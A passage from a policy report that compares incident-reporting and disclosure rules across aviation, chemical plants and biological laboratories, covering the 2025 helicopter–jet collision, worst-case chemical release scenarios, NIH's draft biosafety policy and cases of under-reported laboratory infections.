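Several people had identified the problem years earlier. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group on helicopter traffic. They proposed moving or closing Route 4, a helicopter route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at the permitted 200 feet over the river's eastern bank would have had only about 75 feet between it and a landing airplane. The FAA did not move the route, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The agency also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying such markings were for traffic on the ground.

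In April 2024 an airline pilot reported to ASRS that their plane had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers. The pilot, who was landing on a different runway from the one involved in the accident, asked for better separation from helicopters flying along the river. NASA had published such reports for decades, so secrecy cannot explain why the FAA failed to act on them.

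The FAA also had software that picked out risky encounters from radar data. It flagged 874 in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers had focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, when they should have asked how close the aircraft came to colliding.

Confidentiality did make matters worse in other ways. Most helicopter operators did not know they were setting off alarms in airliners' cockpits, and one changed its procedures once it found out. PSA belonged to the data-sharing program but could not see the radar data on close encounters, and the Army did not belong at all. Even the NTSB needs approval from the program's board to publish information it receives from the program. The FAA had a separate public database of near midair collisions but stopped adding to it in 2021 because of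 a software change.

Controllers told investigators they felt comfortable using their confidential program. But a former safety analyst at the tower said managers had discouraged reporting because it made the facility "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns with them directly. Confidential reporting does little to protect staff who have to raise a problem with a manager in person.

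The NTSB's case summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes in the probable cause the FAA's placement of helicopter Route 4 and its failures to review the available data and act on recommendations. It also lists errors by the helicopter crew and the tower, and cites poor data sharing as a contributing factor. The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

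Among its 50 new recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of them. It also wants the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been involved in one. A public database built from radar should not discourage reporting much, because it would not depend on people reporting their own errors.

### Conditions that other fields may lack

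NASA runs a version of ASRS for US railroads, and health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed similar systems. But copying ASRS does not by itself reproduce the conditions that made it useful to pilots.

One condition for protected reporting is an intermediary that cannot punish the people who report. Pilots report to NASA, which has no power over their licenses and removes names before the FAA sees ordinary reports. By contrast, a laboratory that reports an incident to NIH is reporting to the agency that funds its research.

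Pilots also have something to gain from reporting, because the FAA may find out about an error anyway. Radar, controllers and other crews may all reveal a wrong altitude, and a report that takes a few minutes may save the pilot from a suspension. A promise not to punish gives little reason to report to a researcher who pricks a finger while working alone and expects nobody to notice. Prompt medical care may be a better reason. AI companies can record everything that a model does on their computers, which makes their situation closer to aviation, but the company holds the records, and a regulator may never see them.

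ASRS and the EU regulation protect individuals. They give a pilot or mechanic a reason to report but do not protect an airline's reputation or share price. US laws on AI incidents place the duty to report on the developer. An engineer at an AI company might use a channel like ASRS, but it would give the company itself much less reason to volunteer a report.

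## The right to know: chemical plants and their neighbours

Reports on reactors and airliners go mainly to people who can fix them, but US law on chemical plants also serves people who live close enough to be hurt. It rests on the right-to-know principle, which holds that whoever exposes others to a hazard owes them information about it. The neighbours don't have to explain why they want the information, and the duty exists before anything has gone wrong.

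Congress wrote the right to know about chemical hazards into federal law in 1986, after leaks at two Union Carbide plants. In December 1984, the company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. Hospital staff did not at first know what their patients had inhaled. The following August, a leak from the plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, companies tell local planning committees each year which hazardous chemicals they store, and anyone can ask a committee for the list.

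### Who hears of a release, and when

The 1986 act and later laws created several overlapping duties to report a release.

| Report | Trigger | Clock | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to state and local emergency planners | A listed chemical escapes the site in at least a set quantity | Immediately, then in writing as soon as practicable | The written notice, on request |
| Call to the National Response Center, a federal hotline | A release of at least a set quantity of a hazardous substance | Immediately | Call records, online |
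| Report to the Chemical Safety Board | A release that causes a death, serious injury or substantial property damage | Eight hours | An online database |
| Accident history in a risk management plan | A release from a covered process that causes death, injury, evacuation or significant damage | Six months | The history, through a records request |

The first two triggers are low. For chlorine, the set quantity is 10 pounds. The notice must give the likely health effects and any precautions, such as evacuation, because local officials may have to act on it within minutes.

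The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board investigates chemical accidents much as the NTSB investigates air crashes. Congress created it in 1990 and told it to write a rule for reporting accidents. The Board opened in 1998 without one, and learned of accidents mostly from the news and the National Response Center. Environmental groups sued in 2017, and in February 2019 a federal court gave the Board a year to issue the rule, according to JD Supra. The Board proposed a four-hour reporting deadline but extended it to eight hours after critical comments, according to AIHA's *CSB Approves Final Rule on Accidental Chemical Release Reporting*. The rule took effect in March 2020, more than 29 years after Congress asked for it.

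The rule defines a serious injury as one that requires a hospital stay, and substantial damage as $1 million or more. The eight hours run from the release, even if the plant notices it later. By September 2022 the Board had data on 162 incidents, or about five a month. Of these, 25 involved deaths, 92 serious injuries and 68 substantial damage, according to Inspectioneering's *CSB Issues New Guidance on Accidental Release Reporting Rule* (2022). The Board now keeps a public database of every incident reported since the rule took effect, and updates it quarterly. In 2025 it also began publishing collected incident reports, now in four volumes.

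Accident histories take longer to appear but are more detailed. About 12,000 US plants hold enough of a listed chemical that they must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan lists accidents from the previous five years and gives the cause of each, the harm on and off the site, and what the plant changed afterward.

A plant's accident history can help its neighbors judge the risk of another accident. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the program's rules, reports that about 35 percent of 801 plants with a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013 had another within ten years. Only about 6 percent of all covered plants had any reportable accident between 2014 and 2023. Large plants have more equipment that can fail, so a second accident does not prove bad management. But a family choosing between two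 houses would have reason to prefer the one beside the plant with no recent accidents.

A plant doesn't have to file any of these reports for a near miss in which nothing is released. If the event could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, EPA requires the plant to start investigating within 48 hours, but the company keeps the findings. If a valve at a chemical plant stuck open, as one did at Davis-Besse, and nothing escaped, other plants would not learn of it from these reports.

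### Europe's leaflets and anonymous accidents

The European rules take their name from Seveso, an Italian town where a cloud of dioxin from a chemical plant settled in July 1976. The authorities did not begin to evacuate residents until about two weeks later. The current version, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, requires governments to ensure that people near the most dangerous sites receive safety instructions at least every five years, without having to ask. The public must also have permanent access to a summary of the main accident scenarios at each of these sites. Governments can withhold details to protect security or commercial confidentiality.

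After a major accident, the operator must inform the national authority as soon as practicable. The government then has up to a year to report the accident to the European Commission if it meets any of several criteria. These include one death, six workers in hospital for at least a day, or €2 million of damage on the site. The reports go into eMARS, a public database that the Commission's research center runs. Governments may also submit near misses of particular technical interest, a source of lessons that the US reports lack.

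The public version of eMARS omits the names of the company and the place. An engineer can use it to learn why a storage tank in another country exploded, but a resident cannot use it to look up a nearby plant. In the United States, by contrast, accident histories name the plant, but the worst-case scenarios, which Europeans can read in summary, are mostly available only in guarded reading rooms.

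### How the worst cases went into reading rooms

The 1990 law that created the Chemical Safety Board also required each risk management plan to be public and to describe a hypothetical worst case. For a toxic gas, the plant assumes that its largest vessel or pipe releases all its contents in unfavorable weather. It then calculates how far the gas could travel at a dangerous concentration and how many people live within that distance. The plan also describes a less extreme but more likely accident.

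EPA designed an electronic form for the plans, and many members of its advisory committee wanted them posted on the internet. Before EPA posted them, the FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could search the scenarios for a target without leaving a record. EPA agreed to keep the scenarios offline. But the Freedom of Information Act might have forced it to release them in electronic form, so in 1999 Congress exempted them from the act. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), a joint proposal by EPA and the Department of Justice, recounts this history and summarizes two assessments that the new law required.

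The Justice Department's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) examined the danger of posting the scenarios. According to its official abstract, the risk that terrorists would try to cause a chemical release was "both real and credible". An online database would offer them "one-stop shopping" among 15,000 plants. Much of the information was available elsewhere, but assembling it took time and some technical skill.

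EPA concluded that disclosure would probably make accidents fewer and less severe, but its findings on how people look for information suggested that paper files would not be enough. Local planning committees held data on about 560,000 facilities and received roughly 3,500 requests a year for the location and identity of hazardous chemicals. An environmental group's website that ranked polluters by county drew more than half a million page views a month. Very few people attended public meetings about the worst cases, even when residents had received individual invitations. Publicly available information may reach almost nobody, as with the NRC's notice of the leak at Monticello.

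The two agencies proposed at least 50 federal reading rooms. A visitor would show identification, sign in and read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, though EPA's 2026 proposal gives the limit as ten plants a year. Visitors could take notes but not make copies. At a local reading room, visitors could read the scenarios for any number of plants without showing identification, but only for plants that could affect the area.

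The 1999 law restricts how officials share the scenarios more than what they can say about them. A fire chief may tell a public meeting how far a plant's gas could travel, but may not hand out the page of the plan that gives the figure. The company that wrote a scenario may publish it freely. Officials who deliberately break the rules face fines of up to $1 million for a year's violations. EPA found that the penalties were already having a "chilling effect", with many local officials unwilling to obtain the scenarios.

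The law did not restrict the rest of each plan, including the accident history, and EPA kept those parts online. EPA took them down after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although Congress had not required it to. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* noted that restricting information might be the cheapest way to reduce the risk of an attack, but that it would also make plant owners less accountable. Secrecy costs owners less than hiring guards or switching to safer chemicals.

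### One plant's file, field by field

As an example, a water treatment plant might store chlorine in one-ton cylinders. In the worst case, a chlorine cloud from the plant would travel three miles, over a town of 8,000 people. The table shows who would want each item in the plant's file. The entries for an attacker follow the Justice Department's ranking where it covers an item, and the others are judgments.

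| Item | Resident | Fire crew | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the cloud could travel | Yes, to learn whether home is within it | Yes, to plan an evacuation | High value |
| Number of people within that distance | Little use | Yes, to plan shelters and transport | High value |
| Name of the chemical | Yes, to recognize symptoms | Yes, to choose protective gear | Medium value |
| What would have to fail, and how fast gas would escape | Little use | Yes, to prepare for a leak | Medium value |
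| Walls, sprays and other safeguards | Yes, to judge the plant's precautions | Yes | Low value |
| Past accidents and their causes | Yes | Yes, for training | Little use |
| Changes made after each accident | Yes, to see whether managers learned anything | Little use | Little use |
| Round-the-clock emergency contact | Little use | Yes | Little use |
| Ranking of all US plants by people at risk | Little use | Little use | High value |

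A plant can publish the changes it made after an accident, and give the fire crew its emergency number, without helping an attacker. A national ranking of plants mostly helps someone choosing a target, and the 1999 law forbids officials to release one. But journalists and researchers also want to compare plants, and EPA expected such comparisons to put pressure on the worst ones.

The distance is the hardest item to handle because all three readers want it. Since a resident needs it for one address and an attacker needs it for thousands of plants, the 2000 proposal included an online tool in which people could type an address and learn whether it might be in the danger zone of at least one plant. The tool would not name the plant, so a resident would have to ask local officials or visit a reading room to find out which one it was. It could also give false alarms, because a large site might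 report its location as any point inside its fence. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), a page on the agency's website, still links to this tool.

There is no public evidence that an attacker has ever used a risk management plan to choose or attack a US plant. The 2000 proposal reported that in the previous two years police had stopped two plots to cause industrial chemical releases, but it did not connect either plot to published plans. In 2026 EPA cited a database of 84 deliberate acts against chemical and petrochemical plants, which contained no terrorist attack on a North American plant after the 1970s. It also said it knew of no new data linking public access to increased crime.

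This record suggests that publishing accident histories is safe, since they have been online for long periods. It is weaker evidence about worst-case scenarios, because the government never posted its full database of them. Nobody can tell how much of the safety is due to the reading rooms and how much to attackers' lack of interest.

### The data tool and the Board since 2024

EPA has changed its policy on public information four times since 2017. A 2017 rule would have required plants to answer anyone's request for chemical hazard information within 45 days. EPA withdrew that requirement in 2019, saying it had given too little weight to security, but still required plants to hold a public meeting after a serious accident. In 2024 it again required plants to answer requests, but only from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. About 90 percent of worst-case toxic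 clouds would stay within that distance.

In March 2024 EPA also opened the Public Data Tool, a website with a map of the plants and most of the unrestricted parts of their plans. It included chemical safety sheets, accident histories and contact details for local emergency agencies (letter from the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, 2025), but not the worst-case scenarios.

A year later, EPA's new administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that the agency would reconsider the 2024 rule, which he said ignored the advice of national security experts (EPA (2025)). The tool went offline on April 18, 2025, after chemical industry lobbyists demanded its removal, according to The Lever's *The Government’s Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025).

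In February 2026, EPA proposed restoring a reduced version of the tool and writing it into the regulations. The tool would show each plant's chemicals, accident history, emergency arrangements and scheduled exercises. It would have no map, and people could search only by county or plant name. Plants would no longer have to answer requests themselves, which EPA estimates would save them $12.7 million a year, or roughly $1,000 per plant. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, called the cost of providing information negligible compared with the plants' revenues. It also objected that removing the tool had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal.

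Removing the map would probably inconvenience residents more than attackers. A family living a mile from the county line would have to think to search the next county too, while a patient attacker could search every county in turn. EPA suggests asking the local planning committee for more information, but in its own survey about 1,236 committees, almost a third of the total, were inactive or of unknown status.

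EPA also invited comments on taking the tool offline permanently. It conceded that doing so might deprive emergency responders of critical information and violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post records that people request repeatedly. The rule was still a proposal in late September 2026, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

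The Chemical Safety Board's future is also uncertain. On May 26, 2026, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that the administration had already asked Congress to abolish the Board. The Board still had investigations under way in West Virginia that June, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. If Congress closed it, plants would still have to call the National Response Center and update their accident histories. But no one would receive the eight-hour reports, and the public would depend largely on the companies and their regulators to explain what caused fatal accidents.

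## Exposure, loss and release: what biological laboratories must report

A US chemical plant must report a leak of 10 pounds of chlorine, regardless of who owns the plant or what the chlorine was for. Biological laboratories have no such general rule. Whether a US laboratory must report an accident to the federal government depends on which organism it was handling, whether the organism was genetically modified, and whether the institution receives NIH funding.

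### Select agents

The strictest rule applies to every laboratory, public or private, that holds a select agent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) enforce it jointly. Laboratories must notify either agency immediately of a theft, loss or release, and submit the full form within a week.

APHIS and CDC define a loss as a failure to account for an agent, and a release as either an occupational exposure or the escape of an agent past the primary barriers of the containment area. The usual primary barrier is a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure for handling cultures. If a flask breaks inside the cabinet, it is not a release unless someone touches or inhales the contents, but if it breaks on the floor, it is a release even if nothing leaves the room.

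Laboratories can give the first notice by telephone, fax or email. For a missing agent, the notice must include the estimated quantity, the building and room, and the police agencies that the laboratory has told or intends to tell, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. Hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample have the same duty to report a theft, loss or release.

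Laboratories also find select agents they did not know they had. A researcher leaves and nobody takes over the freezer, or a label uses a microbe name abandoned decades ago. Regulators know of at least 100 such finds since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary of a federal notice by the training company Learn Laws. In September 2026 the CDC proposed a separate form for these finds and an explicit requirement that everyone, registered or not, report them immediately.

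The public sees almost none of what laboratories report. The 2002 law behind the Federal Select Agent Program bars federal agencies from releasing registration and transfer documents in answer to a records request, as the National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* explains. The law also exempts notices of theft, loss and release from disclosure. The public gets an annual report with national totals, such as the program's count of 273 release reports for 2024. The 2023 edition is dated October 2024, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

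The exemption rightly hides which freezers hold anthrax, but it also covers the rest of the notice, including details that would not help a thief, such as how a needle slipped and what training followed. The NRC made a similar mistake when it withheld everything about the plant at Erwin. The exemption does not bind the laboratories, though, so they can publish their own accounts, as Boston University does.

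### Genetically modified material

NIH's current rules, the NIH Guidelines, cover only genetic engineering research, meaning work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that has been spliced together or manufactured) and the microbes and cells that contain them. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that an institution that receives any NIH money for such research must follow the Guidelines in all its work of that kind. The Guidelines therefore also apply to such projects at the same university when a drug company funds them.

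NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days, except for exposures that they must report immediately.

NIH does not currently publish these reports routinely, but anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act (NIH, 2026). NIH warns institutions that it may release a report in full and asks them to mark anything confidential. The chikungunya records from St. Louis became public through such a request. A requester must either suspect that an incident occurred or ask for every report an institution has filed.

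Since June 2025, each institution under the Guidelines has had to post the minutes of its biosafety committee, a local panel that reviews risky experiments, on a public website. If the committee discusses an accident, people may also be able to learn of it from the minutes, long before anyone files a request.

### What falls outside both

Neither rule covers an unmodified pathogen that is not on the select agent list, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Laboratories grow it at BSL-3 because people can catch it by breathing it in, but a laboratory that works with an unmodified strain does not have to tell either federal program about an exposure.

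This gap grew on January 16, 2025, when the government removed five agents from the list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Three of them were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that normally infect livestock. In people, they cause brucellosis, a recurring fever that can last for months. The bacteria have long been a common cause of laboratory-acquired infection. If a worker is accidentally pricked with *Brucella*, the laboratory no longer has to report it immediately, as it did before the change, unless it had genetically modified the strain.

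The Guidelines don't cover companies that take no NIH money, even when those companies modify microbes. The standard US biosafety handbook, which CDC and NIH publish together, recommends that every laboratory report potential exposures to its occupational health provider immediately and decide in advance which outside authorities to notify. But as GAO points out, the handbook is only advisory.

More general laws cover some of the remaining cases, mostly after someone becomes ill. Employers must tell workplace safety regulators within 24 hours if an accident puts an employee in hospital, and doctors must report certain diseases, including tuberculosis and brucellosis, to health departments. Some cities, such as Boston, have their own rules.

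GAO has recommended for years that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work. As of December 2025, the government had not acted on the recommendation.

### The draft NIH policy

The policy that NIH proposed on August 19, 2026, would close much of the gap. It would replace the Guidelines and cover laboratory research with any microbe that causes disease in people. It would also cover toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that destroy brain tissue), and genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants. The policy would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. If an institution broke the rules, NIH could add conditions to its grants or end them.

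Companies without NIH funding would stay outside, although NIH encourages them to comply voluntarily. The table gives five examples.

| Laboratory and material | Select agent rule | NIH Guidelines | Draft NIH policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-funded university, modified Ebola virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIH-funded university, ordinary tuberculosis bacteria | No | No | Yes |
| NIH-funded university, modified tomato plant | No | Yes | No |
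| Company without NIH money, ordinary Ebola virus | Yes | No | No |
| Company without NIH money, modified seasonal flu virus | No | No | No |

Under the draft, an institution would notify NIH within 24 hours, and send a full report within 30 days, of any of these:

- a confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection
- a loss of containment that could endanger the community
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures, equipment failures and missing agents that may threaten public health
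- an exposure at BSL-2 that needs treatment specific to the agent, beyond basic first aid
- a violation at any level, such as starting an experiment without the committee's approval

The BSL-3 trigger includes many near misses. A laboratory would have to report a failed exhaust fan that could have let a pathogen escape, even if the backup fan took over as designed. The NRC's precursor program depends on the same kind of report.

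At BSL-2, the draft would in one respect require less reporting than the Guidelines do. Laboratories must now report every overt exposure to modified material immediately. Under the draft, they would have to report an exposure only if the worker needed agent-specific treatment, and some agents have none. If a worker were stuck by a needle carrying a virus for which no drug or vaccine exists, NIH might not learn of the exposure until she fell ill. The requirement to report a "potential" infection might cover her case, but the draft does not define the term.

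A needle that pierces a glove but not the skin is also a doubtful case. "Any incident" at BSL-3 seems to include it, but the exposures the draft lists as examples all involve an injury or a request for medical treatment.

Institutions would not have to report less serious incidents to NIH. Most animal bites and scratches at BSL-1 and BSL-2 would be reported only to the biosafety committee. Minor spills of low-risk agents would generally need no report if staff cleaned them up properly. Institutions would not need to tell NIH that a worker had taken precautionary drugs against a germ unrelated to the experiment, such as herpes B virus from a monkey, unless the worker became infected.

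Confidential reports of near misses would go to a new national data center, which would de-identify them. NIH promises not to use the reports in enforcement or funding decisions, as long as nothing escaped into the environment and nobody was infected. This resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots, except that under NIH's draft, only institutions could submit reports. A technician worried about a hazard that her university ignored could not report it to the center herself.

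### Posting and redaction

Laboratories would have to post incident reports even for incidents too minor to report to NIH, and keep every report online for at least five years. They would post NIH's final response alongside each report sent to the agency. NIH would also publish an annual summary of incidents.

The deadline for posting is weak. An institution would have 30 days, but for a serious incident that period would start only when NIH gave its final response. The draft requires NIH to respond "in a timely manner" and sets no deadline. For a minor incident, the 30 days would start when the institution finished its own review, which has no deadline either. A report of a mouse bite in March could therefore be online in April while the report of a laboratory-acquired infection from the same week was still awaiting NIH's response. NIH's reporting form already has an initial version, and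 NIH could solve the problem by requiring institutions to post that version by a fixed date.

NIH also states on the form that institutions may redact trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as details that would directly compromise institutional or national security. They may not redact anything that is widely available elsewhere, and NIH expressly includes the names of the pathogens they study, even select agents. For example, a university that had published papers on anthrax could not hide that an accident involved anthrax. Each institution would write and apply its own redaction criteria, but NIH would receive the full report and could check for excessive redaction.

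Under the posting rule, a university would have to publish its own report of a select agent incident, although the 2002 law would still bar CDC from releasing the laboratory's notice of the same event. However, the draft allows research that another federal agency regulates to "proceed under the oversight" of that agency, and a university could argue that this clause exempts select agent work from posting. NIH probably does not intend this, since its form has a box for incidents that the institution has also reported to CDC. The final text should make clear whether select agent work is exempt.

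The public comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and the policy was still a draft in early December. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the current rules will apply until at least June 2027.

### One needlestick, four timetables

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a technician injecting a mouse in a BSL-3 laboratory at an NIH-funded university sticks the needle through her glove and into her thumb. She tells her supervisor at once and goes to the clinic. What was in the syringe determines who else learns of the accident.

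The table compares ordinary *Brucella*, a genetically modified strain of it, and the unmodified tularemia bacterium, which is a select agent. The last column shows what would happen if the draft policy were in force.

| Who learns of it | Ordinary *Brucella*, present rules | Modified *Brucella*, present rules | Tularemia, present rules | Any of the three, draft policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University safety staff | March 1, under the university's own policy | March 1 | March 1 | March 1 |
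| NIH | Never | March 1; any fuller report by March 31 | Never | By March 2; full report by March 31 |
| Select agent program | Never | Never | March 1; full form by March 8 | The same dates, for tularemia only |
| Public | No set date | On request | As part of a national total, perhaps in October 2028 | About May 15, if NIH responds in 15 days |

If the technician had been exposed to ordinary *Brucella*, doctors would probably give her three weeks of antibiotics, and no federal biosafety agency would hear about the exposure. If she fell ill anyway, her doctor would have to report the illness to the health department. Symptoms usually take two to four weeks to appear but can take months.

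The law gives agencies 20 working days to answer a records request, so a journalist who knew to file one on April 1 about the accident with the modified strain would be entitled to an answer by April 29. In practice, agencies often take much longer. The accident might appear sooner in the committee's minutes.

With tularemia, the public would see only that the number of releases for 2027 was one higher, and would see it in October 2028 if the annual report appears as quickly as the one for 2023 did.

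The May 15 date in the last column is the university's deadline for posting the documents, 75 days after the accident. This assumes that NIH would respond 15 days after the full report, as it did in the chikungunya case. If NIH took six months, the public might have to wait until the end of October.

The wait would not endanger the neighbors in this example, because neither disease spreads easily from person to person. If the syringe had contained the SARS virus, people who had met the technician would need a warning within days. The draft does not provide one, because its reporting section does not require institutions to tell the local health department, although its form has a box to tick if they have.

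### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

Some pathogen research worries governments because of what it may create, even without an accident. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Such research makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could seriously harm society.

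The policy requires scientists to report certain unexpected results. For example, a team studying immunity to a flu virus in ferrets might find that the virus has begun to spread more easily. If the work may now count as dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not require anyone to report a laboratory accident, so if a student caught the altered virus, any duty to report her infection would come from the other rules. The policy leaves the select agent regulations unchanged.

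On transparency, the policy addresses part of a criticism GAO made six months earlier. *High Risk Research*, published in January 2026, examined how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH and CDC, reviews the risks of pathogen research before funding or approving it. The study was about these reviews rather than accidents. NIH officials told GAO that their agency had supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by an earlier policy on research that could be misused. HHS sent the White House information on the riskiest projects and their precautions but did not publish it. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, another part of HHS, said nobody required them to.

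GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the number of projects involving higher-risk research. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but promised to be open once a new policy was in place.

The July policy creates an independent body to review proposals that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. Each year the body must publish its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. This gives the public the outcomes GAO asked for. But the funding agencies' annual reports, which cover how to assess and reduce risks, will go to White House officials. Universities must tell their main federal funder each year about any such research that others pay for, and the government will treat that information as proprietary where appropriate.

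Agencies had until mid-November to publish guidance on carrying out the policy. In the meantime, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept on hold projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous.

### Canada and Great Britain

GAO compared US biosafety documents with those of ten other members of the G20 group of large economies. It found that Canada, Australia and China had language comparable to most of the extra US precautions for high-risk agents and research. It did not check how well any of them enforced their rules.

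Canada's reporting rule is simpler than the American ones because it does not depend on who funds the work. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, almost anyone who works with a microbe that can cause human disease needs a federal license, unless the microbe is among the least dangerous. License holders must tell the Public Health Agency of Canada without delay about any accident that has or may have infected someone. They must also report releases, thefts and losses. After an exposure, they must file a follow-up report within 15 days for the most security-sensitive agents and within 30 days for others. The license holder would report the technician's needlestick to the same national agency whether or not the *Brucella* was modified, and whether she worked for a university or a drug company.

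The reports go into a national surveillance system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, which has operated since December 2015. The agency publishes a yearly analysis of exposures by type of laboratory, kind of accident and underlying cause. Other laboratories can learn from the analysis, and researchers can use its national figures. But it does not name the institutions, so a resident of Winnipeg, home to Canada's BSL-4 laboratory, cannot use it to look up that laboratory's record.

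In Great Britain, the duty to report is part of general workplace safety law. Employers must report any incident that released, or could have released, a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness, so near misses are included. They must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, by the quickest practicable means and send a report within ten days. A separate rule requires immediate notice of any accident in which a significant, unintended release of genetically modified organisms creates a hazard. Genetic modification can therefore add a second reporting duty in Britain, while in the United States it may be the only reason a laboratory must report to a federal biosafety program. The British regulator does not routinely publish individual reports, and journalists there have had to request them under freedom of information law.

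Canada and Britain both collect reports from more kinds of laboratories than the NIH draft would cover. But the draft would give the public more detail about each incident than either country does, including the institution's name.

### What governments owe one another

An infection that begins in a laboratory can spread to other countries. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require a government to assess an alarming health event within 48 hours of learning of it. If the event might become an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment.

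Officials must always notify WHO of even a single case of SARS, smallpox, wild polio or a new type of human flu. For other diseases, they must notify WHO if the event meets at least two of four conditions: it is serious, it is unusual, it threatens to spread abroad, or it threatens to disrupt travel and trade. These rules apply equally to a laboratory worker who catches SARS at work and a patient who catches it at a market. A technician who pricks a thumb but isn't infected would not qualify.

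As with the nuclear convention adopted after Chernobyl, governments must give this notice to each other and to an international body, but the regulations don't require them to tell the public. WHO normally shares what it learns with other governments in confidence first. It may inform the public if news of the event is already out and people need reliable information. The United States, which has the most to report under its own laboratory rules, left WHO in January 2026, so it is unclear whether the regulations still bind it.

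The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. To reduce suspicion, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and they expanded the exchange in 1991. Each government is supposed to report by April 15 on its maximum-containment laboratories, biodefense programs and vaccine plants, and on any unusual outbreaks of disease. No form covers laboratory accidents, so one would appear only if it caused an outbreak unusual enough to list. The commitment is political and is not part of the treaty. Only about half of the members file in a typical year, and some let only other governments read their reports.

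## Under-reporting and concealment in laboratories

Reporting rules can work only if someone notices an accident and is willing to report it. David Manheim (2021), in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, lists three ways a laboratory accident can stay unknown: nobody notices it, a worker notices it but tells no one, or a worker reports it to an institution or government that keeps it from the public. In the table, the time between an event and public knowledge of it ranges from hours to 13 years.

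| Event | When it happened | When officials knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax release, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union | April 1979 | April 1979 | 1992, when Russia's president admitted the cause |
| Tularemia infections, Boston University | May and September 2004 | November 2004 | January 2005 |
| *Brucella* infection, Texas A&M University | February 2006 | April 2007 | April 2007 |
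| Flu virus mix-up, CDC | January 2014 | Late May 2014 (the flu laboratory); early July (the agency's leaders) | July 11, 2014 |
| *Brucella* leak, Lanzhou, China | July and August 2019 | November 2019 | December 2019 |
| Detached air hose, University of Wisconsin | December 2019 | February 2020 (NIH) | April 2023 |
| Death of a plague researcher, Irkutsk, Russia | October 1–2, 2026 | October 2, 2026 | October 2, 2026, from news reports; the cause is unconfirmed |

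### Infections and leaks that nobody notices

A laboratory worker can catch an infection without anyone remembering an accident. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens dangerous enough to serve as weapons or to need similar safeguards. Some of the infections were discovered only because routine blood tests found antibodies in workers who had not known they were infected. These infections were probably mild and unlikely to spread, but the precautions had failed in a way nobody could explain.

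Workers may also be wrong about what they are handling. Three researchers at Boston University caught tularemia in 2004 while working with what they believed was a harmless strain of the bacterium that causes it. Two fell ill in May and the third in September, but the university did not recognize the cause until the autumn. The neighbors were in no danger, but the third researcher might have avoided infection if someone had tested the first two in May. The university told health officials in November, and the public found out in January 2005, while the university was seeking approval for a BSL-4 laboratory. The university now publishes reports of incidents as minor as mouse bites.

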